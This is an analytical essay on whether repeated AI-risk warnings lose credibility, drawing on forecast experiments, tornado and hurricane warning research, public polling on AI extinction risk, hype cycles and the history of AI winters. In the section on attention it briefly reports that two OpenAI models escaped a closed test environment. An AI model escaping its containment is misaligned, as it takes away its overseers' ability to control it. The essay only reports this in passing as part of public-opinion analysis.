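Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, worked out when a flat recommendation is better than a probability. In each of 100 rounds, their 240 players could either risk losing 100 tokens or avoid the risk by paying a fixed price, 75 tokens for half of the players and 25 for the rest. The chance of the loss changed every round but averaged 50 percent. Some players saw that round's probability, some saw a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither.

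A player who would have to pay 75 tokens to avoid the risk, and who knows only the average chance of a loss, should take the risk by default, because the expected loss is 50 tokens. That player should pay only when the forecast chance of a loss is above 75 percent. A player who would have to pay 25 tokens should pay by default and take the risk only when the forecast chance is below 25 percent.

| Share of correct choices | Keeping to the default, price 75 | Leaving the default, price 75 | Keeping to the default, price 25 | Leaving the default, price 25 |
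|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% | 22% | 70% | 28% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Both | 83% | 82% | 83% | 91% |

Recommendations worked best when they told people to do what they would have done anyway. Probabilities were much better at getting people to change course, and Bolton and Katok think the cry-wolf effect explains why. A player who sees an 80 percent forecast fail can tell that such forecasts should fail about one time in five, while a failed recommendation with no probability just looks wrong. Based on their estimates, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of a player leaving the default by about 9 percent when the player saw only a recommendation, and by about 5 percent when the player could see the probability.

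False alarms did not make players less willing to follow advice to stick with the default. Players who stopped trusting the forecast went back to what they would have done without one, which was already the advised choice.

Giving players both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the gains, because the recommendation spared them the arithmetic and the probability prevented the worst of the cry-wolf effect. Bolton and Katok then tested whether explaining how they calculated the recommendation could replace the probability, and found little evidence that it could.

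People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students look for faulty products with the help of an alarm system. Some had a system that was right 90 percent of the time, more often than they were on their own. But they were about as confident in their own judgment as in the system, and they used it too little. Students who learned after each decision whether they had been right trusted and used the good system more. But feedback didn't stop other students from relying on a worse system that they should have ignored.

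### Hurricanes and tornadoes

False alarms may have a different effect when lives are at risk than they do in a salting game. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a fairly ordinary difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. But casualty records don't show what people did when they heard a warning, so the link to ignored warnings is an inference. Simmons and Sutter also found that earlier warnings saved about as many people as false alarms harmed, so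 they did not conclude that forecasters should warn less. They thought the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by giving up earlier warnings to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to examine the steps between false alarms and people's responses to later warnings. People's opinions of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on how well it had performed where they lived. Those who thought it was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. These findings support the cry-wolf effect at each step, although the last step covers only what people said they would do.

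The best-known evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from two hurricanes in 1996. The governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, the governor gave almost the same order for Hurricane Fran, which also hit North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed residents outside shops within two weeks of Fran. About 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, so the false alarm had not kept people at home. Three quarters made the same choice both times. Of those who said they wouldn't leave next time, only a few mentioned false alarms, and most thought their house was safe.

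But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left for it even if Bertha had made some of them sceptical. One earlier false alarm is also a mild test of whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. And Bertha was a real hurricane that hit the neighbouring state, whereas the boy in the fable invented the wolf. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that the effect of a near miss depends on the kind of near miss.

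Dow and Cutter did find a loss of trust in officials, but residents still took the hurricane seriously. When asked for their most reliable source, 15 to 18 percent named the Weather Channel and only 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office. Residents were following the storm themselves and deciding whether it threatened their own house.

### The false alarms people notice

The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. It doesn't tell the public when this happens, so people have to form their own impression.

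In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the actual average for their counties was about 87 percent. Nearly a third lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The perceived and actual ratios were uncorrelated, so people in counties with many false alarms were no more likely to think there were many.

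Part of the reason is that people use the term differently. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people what a false alarm was. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, because a spotter had made a mistake or, some thought, the forecasters were lying. About 7 percent described siren tests and broken equipment. Someone using the second definition could hear ten warnings, see ten threatening storms pass without a tornado, and count no false alarms.

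The two surveys had different results on how false alarms affect behaviour. Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within weeks of 17 storms and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio were less likely to act. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds of taking shelter, rather than doing nothing, by about 5 percent. The perceived ratio made no difference. Lim and colleagues found that the actual ratio made no difference, while people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have protected themselves.

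Neither result is easy to explain. A ratio people don't notice shouldn't obviously change what they do, though they may pick up habits from experience or from neighbours without keeping count. The opposite result from Lim and colleagues could come from reversed cause and effect, since people who have repeatedly taken shelter for nothing will remember the false alarms better than people who didn't take shelter.

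Trainor and colleagues' 804 interviews cover at most 17 different ratios, because everyone in a county shares one actual ratio, and only 11 percent of the households in the sample responded. They urge caution about their results. Lim and colleagues surveyed far more people, but they relied on a paid online panel remembering past storms, in a region where nearly every county has a high ratio. I think false alarms probably make some people slower to shelter from tornadoes. The evidence doesn't support the fable's version, in which a whole village stops responding after two or three false alarms.

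People may welcome a false alarm. When Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt when a tornado did not arrive, relief and gratitude went up a lot and anger did not change. After a false alarm, 44 percent said they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, so some must have agreed with both.

### When no warning comes

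Forecasters who issue fewer warnings raise fewer false alarms but miss more real events. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues tested this trade-off by running a forecasting model on old earthquake records from volcanoes. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have raised 40 false alarms. If officials had closed the summit every time the model raised an alarm, they would still have avoided about 90 percent of the losses, because the losses from closing a hiking trail are small compared with those from 63 deaths.

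That calculation assumes that people obey the fortieth closure as readily as the first, and the cry-wolf effect casts doubt on this. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest ways to make frequent warnings easier to live with. One is to keep an alert in force until the risk has stayed low for several days, rather than switching it on and off. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, this rule would have put the volcano under warning on 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the deaths.

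They also argue that misses do more lasting damage to trust. In 1976 officials evacuated people living around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, and the eruption they feared never came. Later reviews judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, people still criticise the failures to warn before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985, and before Ontake and Whakaari. (The paper mistakenly puts the evacuation on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, and dates the Colombian eruption to 1975.)

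The contrast is plausible, but those misses were also disasters, and people may be angrier about the deaths than about the forecasting. A fairer comparison would include eruptions that nobody predicted and that hurt nobody. Misses also don't always lower the trust people report. In the salting game, the students whose computer missed 11 of 18 freezing nights gave the forecasts the highest average trust rating of any group, even though they ignored the advice.

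### Climate forecasts with dates

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are more like warnings about AI than storm warnings are, because they take years or decades to prove right or wrong, rather than days. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected such forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), 48 of the 79 forecasts had passed their date by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. Fischbeck complained that so many of the forecasts gave a date with no uncertainty.

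The forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did, so the public mostly heard from the people who were most certain and often knew the least. In the laboratory, admitting uncertainty protects trust when a forecast fails, but outside the laboratory it may also mean that fewer people hear the forecast.

Rode told Labroots (2021) that a string of failed apocalyptic forecasts "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science". This is a reasonable worry, but counting failed forecasts doesn't measure trust. A test would have to check whether people who remember the failures believe climate scientists less, and Lim and colleagues' tornado survey suggests that many people wouldn't remember them. The failures are also no evidence against global warming, because the planet can be heating up even if civilisation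 doesn't collapse by a particular year.

Rode and Fischbeck say that people who want the public to believe big predictions should start by getting small ones right. For climate, that means regularly forecasting things people can check within a few years and giving an honest range of error.

### What carries over to AI

Most of these hazards recur, and people learn within days whether each warning was right. The students in the salting experiment found out the next morning whether they had wasted their money. Someone who hears that AI could cause human extinction gets no such feedback, so the warning can't turn out to be a false alarm the way a tornado warning can. The listener may still get tired of hearing it, but that would be alarm fatigue, which these experiments mostly didn't test.

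Unlike an AI company, the Weather Service also has nothing to sell to the people it warns. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local forecasters thought there were fewer false alarms, so people who suspect that an AI company's warnings are advertising might well think there are more. None of these studies tested warnings from a speaker who profits from the danger, and the results could easily be worse for one who does.

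An ordinary person can also act on a tornado warning, for example by going down to the basement for half an hour. People have no similar way to protect themselves from most of the dangers that AI companies describe. The companies usually want governments to act, and whether voters support a law is a different question from whether they take shelter.

The findings about probabilities are more useful, because people who warn about AI usually want others to leave the default, which is to go on building and using the technology. In Bolton and Katok's game, false alarms most weakened flat recommendations to leave the default, and stating a probability helped. But the probabilities were correct, and players had 100 rounds to see this. Nobody can check Amodei's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI in the same way. LeClerc's students also took too little notice of a risk of about one in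 five, so an honest estimate might reassure people more than it should.

The difference between actual and perceived false alarms probably applies to AI warnings too. People who lived through dozens of false tornado warnings often didn't think of them as false, so even a complete list of failed AI predictions wouldn't show whether the public thinks AI companies have cried wolf. Researchers would have to ask people and then watch what they do.

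The closest match is probably the warnings that AI companies send to software maintainers about flaws in their code. They arrive repeatedly, and maintainers can usually check each one fairly soon and can act on it if it is right. Curl's maintainers, who rejected more than half of the reports from Anthropic's scanning service, are in much the same position as the salting students. If false alarms about AI are making people stop responding, maintainers' response times would be a good place to look for evidence.

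## Whether audiences have stopped listening to AI warnings

Critics who say that AI companies have cried wolf usually mean that people have stopped listening, or soon will. That could mean a decline in any of four things: attention to new warnings, belief in the danger, trust in the speaker, and willingness to act. These can change independently. For example, a voter could read a warning and believe it, but think the company behind it is dishonest and still do nothing.

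### Attention

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how widely three researchers' posts about their safety-related resignations spread. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", passed 100 million views within days.

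If each warning had made the public less willing to listen, Coxon's should have done worst, but it got about 16 times as many views as Leike's. The counts are rough, since one person can view a post several times and the figure for Sharma covers only two days, but that can't explain so large a gap. A more serious objection is that all three posts are famous. People could be ignoring most warnings about AI while one occasionally spreads, and comparing the best-known ones wouldn't reveal that.

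Geoffrey Hinton, a more senior figure than Coxon, had already given a similar warning. After leaving Google in 2023, he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. So the circumstances probably explain the difference.

One difference was that colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Besides Evan Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but it adds less than agreement from outsiders would, because they worked for the same company Coxon had.

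Another difference was public opinion of AI data centres, which Lichtenberg reports turned negative in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices, and at least 71 percent in two other polls opposed having one nearby. People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe bad news about the companies responsible, even if they aren't worried about extinction.

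The evidence had changed too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the statement on pacing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Readers who had heard about this might take a resignation more seriously than readers in 2024 would have.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. In a related process, an information cascade, people copy others because the crowd seems to know more than they do.

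A crowd like that may know very little. Suppose, for example, that people judge a warning one after another. Each person has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and each can see what the earlier people decided. If the first two endorse the warning, the third should endorse it even with a hunch that it is wrong, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's endorsement and so is in the same position, as is everyone after that. The chance that the first two hunches are both right is 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9. When the first two people agree, they and everyone who follows them are therefore wrong one time in five, however many people follow.

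Coxon's reach is good evidence that people will still look at a warning about AI. It is almost no evidence that the warning is right, because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one.

### Belief in the danger

The polling company YouGov first asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has repeated the question several times since.

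| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The fall to 36 percent that MarketingProfs reported is the best sign in these figures of a cry-wolf effect. It came around the time Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the warnings. Concern then recovered, and YouGov found that most of the rise came between March and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon's post.

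Other attitudes to AI followed a similar path, however. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026, according to Semafor. A simpler explanation for the dip is that people liked AI more for a while and then less, since failed predictions of extinction would have given them no obvious reason to grow more relaxed about AI in general at the same time.

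The YouGov series has other weaknesses. The April 2023 survey had three questions and 20,810 respondents. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people about extinction after 29 other questions, several of them about deepfakes, lost jobs and other worries, which may have affected the answers. The 2026 survey's margin of error was 3.8 points, so the difference between 43 and 45 percent means little. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent could be more concerned than someone who thinks it is 20 percent but prefers not to dwell on it.

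People are also more likely to express a worry when a pollster suggests it. When researchers asked British adults, without giving them a list, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, about 9 percent mentioned AI and 58 percent mentioned climate change.

YouGov polls people who signed up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out all such polls because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Such a bias matters less for a trend than for a single figure, provided it stays about the same from poll to poll.

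Roser instead compares five surveys that recruited people at random. More Americans were negative about AI than positive in all five. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021, although Pew described AI slightly differently then. In an October survey by the polling company Ipsos, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

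Quinnipiac University asked in September how concerned people were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, or 73 percent in all. YouGov's figure in the spring was 45 percent, but it recruited its respondents differently and asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, which is a much stronger claim than that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Coxon made more people worried.

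A closer comparison suggests that the post changed few minds, at least about how fast AI should develop. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In late September, two weeks after the post, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put the figure at 64 percent (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The polls aren't exactly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 percent did, but they show no sign of a jump.

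Political allegiance seems to matter more than any single warning. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings without a catastrophe, and neither became calmer, as both should have if unfulfilled warnings made people stop worrying.

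These polls are strong evidence against the claim that the public has stopped believing in the danger, but weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect. Lost jobs and electricity bills could have raised concern even if old predictions made it rise slightly less than it otherwise would have. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who remember failed warnings with similar people who don't. Few AI warnings have clearly failed, so most of the public may never have experienced a false alarm.

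People who come to hear a warning can still change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard book talk raised its audience's estimates of the danger, and that 96 percent of those who answered afterward agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who have lost all interest in the subject are unlikely to attend such a talk, so the survey can't show whether they would still listen.

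### Trust in the speaker

Americans have little trust in businesses or politicians to handle AI. Semafor reports that in the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 27 percent of Americans said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

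The question about businesses covers every firm that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, and is about how they will behave, not whether their warnings are honest. Distrust of a company's conduct can make its warnings more frightening. Someone who thinks a chemical company is careless will readily believe its admission that the plant might explode, while someone who thinks it exaggerates for publicity will believe it less. A person who answers that businesses can't be trusted with AI might mean that they are careless or that they exaggerate, so low trust is compatible with high concern. Amodei's "crisis of trust" could therefore leave people hostile to his company but convinced by its warnings.

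Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that the public has begun to believe the chief executives' warnings. The column, whose author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, cites a survey in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would do mostly harm. Those voters agree with the executives, but they might have got the idea from films, Hinton, or a chatbot that alarmed them.

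An experiment could test how much people's response to a warning about AI depends on who gives it. Researchers would show people the same warning, attributed to a chief executive who is selling shares, an employee who has just resigned, or a professor with no stake in the industry. If people rated the danger lower when the warning came from the chief executive, that would show that commercial interest makes AI companies somewhat less credible. The size of the difference would also show how much of people's doubt comes from the speaker and how much from the claim.

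### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to AI could be growing but going to the wrong danger. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

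Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should also have made present harms seem smaller.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
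|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six results go the other way. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, only the first, +0.18, is clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

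This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make a person indifferent to bias or lost jobs, but it has limits. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who read the headlines once and answered straight afterwards. The control group read nothing, so part of any effect could come from reading about AI at all. Most importantly, participants could rate every danger highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that concern about long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

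*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on political agendas, research money and regulators' time. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

A researcher in AI governance looked for such effects in late 2023, after the first wave of extinction warnings, and mostly didn't find them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and jobs as well as larger dangers. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. But Britain's AI safety summit that November devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects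 connected with extinction. The researcher worked closer to people who worry about extinction than to their critics, and a few months is a short time for funding or laws to change direction.

Swoboda and colleagues add that even if talk of extinction did increase hype and investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms. They note that AI companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. The risk to their brands is a reason to expect companies to keep dealing with some of these harms, though they will probably start with the ones that embarrass them.

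### Willingness to act

Americans say they want the government to act on AI. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in late September about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would like to slow development but not stop it, which is less than the gloomiest speakers ask for.

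Few people have done much more about the risk of extinction than agree with a pollster, which takes no effort. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure. It gives several psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate exponential growth, and few would guess that something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. Extinction warnings also don't connect to people's own lives.

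The paper tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described a worry that needs no explaining when he told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks doing his job on the interstate all day and night.

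A test of messages measures what people say they might do, and these organisations wanted messages that would persuade people to support new rules. Still, their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's and the protests over data centres. People evidently will act against AI companies when the harm is local. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites.

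None of this shows that listeners have grown tired of extinction warnings. Repetition can't have weakened a message that never moved people to act. The cry-wolf complaint could explain the lack of action only if the same message had worked better on people hearing it for the first time, but the paper's explanations would apply equally to them.

### Fatigue among security staff

The clearest complaint of fatigue comes from people whose job is to respond to warnings. Shubham Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, wrote on 2 December that researchers using AI were turning one software flaw after another into a media event (*can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, Shah 2026). He says this is tiring out defenders and fears that they will be "a lot slower to respond" when a flaw appears that really could break the internet.

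Shah contrasts flaws such as log4shell, which attackers could exploit easily and on a huge scale, with recent ones such as java4shell, which affects a limited set of chips and is awkward to use. Both kinds are real and need fixing, so the problem is mostly alarm fatigue rather than the cry-wolf effect. Shah proposes that researchers declare an emergency only when a flaw is easy to exploit and likely to lead to mass break-ins. Managers who see a flaw on the news make their staff respond to it, so the coverage takes up staff time even when the staff don't think the flaw is urgent.

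Withholding warnings can also do harm. Shah's team had found the java4shell flaw by 22 September but judged it too impractical to matter, and regrets not reporting it to Oracle, the company responsible for Java. Filtering out unimportant warnings will sometimes remove one that somebody needed, as the missed freezing nights in the salting experiment showed.

Shah describes an impression and a fear, and gives no figures on how quickly anyone has installed fixes. The people raising these alarms are mostly security researchers rather than AI companies' executives. But the surge in software flaws has made warnings so frequent that fatigue is very plausible among the people who receive them, much more so than among voters who see an extinction story every few months.

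### Politicians

Politicians reacted to Coxon faster than they had to earlier resignations. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. These reactions show that some politicians were paying attention to the warnings and perhaps believed them, but their proposals were still far from becoming law.

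On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Then on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The change in tone was real but small, and the warnings may not have caused it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, a month before the midterm elections. His own voters were less alarmed. In September only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 53 percent of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Trump could have softened his language because voters were unhappy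 about jobs and data centres, without believing anything Coxon wrote.

### Fear that leads to violence

The villagers in the fable do too little, but frightened people can also do something terrible. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint that Platformer describes, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". The attacks don't show that any particular warning or speaker led to them.

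Altman responded by calling the public's fear justified and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer condemned the violence but found the request odd from someone who had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If that was true, toning down the rhetoric would mislead people. The column's better suggestion is to give frightened people lawful ways to act, because those who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. It adds that OpenAI has lobbied against several such laws.

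## How danger claims fit into AI hype cycles

How dangerous people think AI is depends partly on how powerful they think it is. If AI products disappointed their buyers, many people would probably find warnings about AI less believable too. Writers on technology often describe rises and falls in expectations with the hype cycle, a chart that Jackie Fenn of the American research firm Gartner drew in 1995.

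### Five stages and two curves

Gartner divides a technology's life into five stages.

1. Innovation trigger: a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment: trials disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers go out of business. Investors keep paying the others only if their products improve.
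4. Slope of enlightenment: businesses learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers bring out second and third versions.
5. Plateau of productivity: the benefits are clear, and most of the market starts to adopt it.

Gartner says innovations often take three to five years to go through the whole cycle, though some "fall off along the way". That exception makes the model hard to refute, because technologies that recover count as evidence for it, while those that disappear don't count against it.

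Fenn's curve combines one curve that rises and falls with people's enthusiasm and another that climbs as the technology improves. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), which looks back at an earlier wave of AI, points out that researchers have barely explained how the two interact. The difference matters for warnings because a dangerous ability depends on how good the technology is, not on how people feel about it, so a model could learn to build exploits even while its maker's share price was collapsing.

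### How often technologies follow the curve

In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts. The first, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, emergent computing, which most people have never heard of, and speech recognition, which looked nearly finished but took decades longer. According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that major technologies had gone unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream, and that many others died. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's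 predictions held up "not that well".

The Economist also traced breakthrough technologies over time in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of them go from excitement to despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disillusionment never recover.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle chart by debating market forecasts, conversations with clients and Google Trends. The chart therefore reflects expert opinion and can't independently confirm the theory the analysts used to draw it. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, found in preliminary runs that feedback between expectations, media coverage and technical progress can make expectations overshoot. So the pattern is possible, but a technology need not crash after its peak or recover after a crash.

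### How promises become obligations

Gartner's chart shows expectations falling but does little to explain why. Van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), argues that promises turn into requirements. It covers a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations protected the project but also shaped what the researchers had to work on.

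Suppose a laboratory promises a machine that translates Russian. A ministry pays for it and asks for a working version within five years. The researchers are now obliged to deliver one, and the ministry can check whether they have. If the machine is late, the researchers can ask for more time or promise something smaller. If it is late again, the ministry may stop paying, and the next laboratory with a translation machine will struggle to persuade anyone to listen.

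Researchers call the study of this process the sociology of expectations (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). According to *A Sociology of Expectations*, failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries. People who warn about AI can lose their shared credibility in the same way.

### The AI winters

AI researchers have twice lost much of their funding after failing to deliver what they had promised, in periods now known as AI winters. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened by 1968. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding for it disappeared.

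Britain's Science Research Council then asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply at every step. A program that considers ten options at each step faces a hundred combinations after two steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that Lighthill's categories left out the study of intelligence for its own sake. The council cut its support anyway, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut back on open-ended AI research in the 1970s.

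Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and Britain and the United States soon started large programmes too. Other governments felt they had to match Japan's promise, much as in the television race that van Lente studied. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA again cut its spending on AI soon afterwards.

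The first AI boom also included claims of danger. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed that quotation. In the same article he said that computers that took control might keep us as pets, if we were lucky. By 1978 the prediction had clearly failed, but the warning was still untested because the kind of machine that worried Minsky didn't exist yet. Governments cut funding because AI programs didn't work, and had no reason to decide whether working ones would be dangerous.

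### Whether a sincere warning is hype

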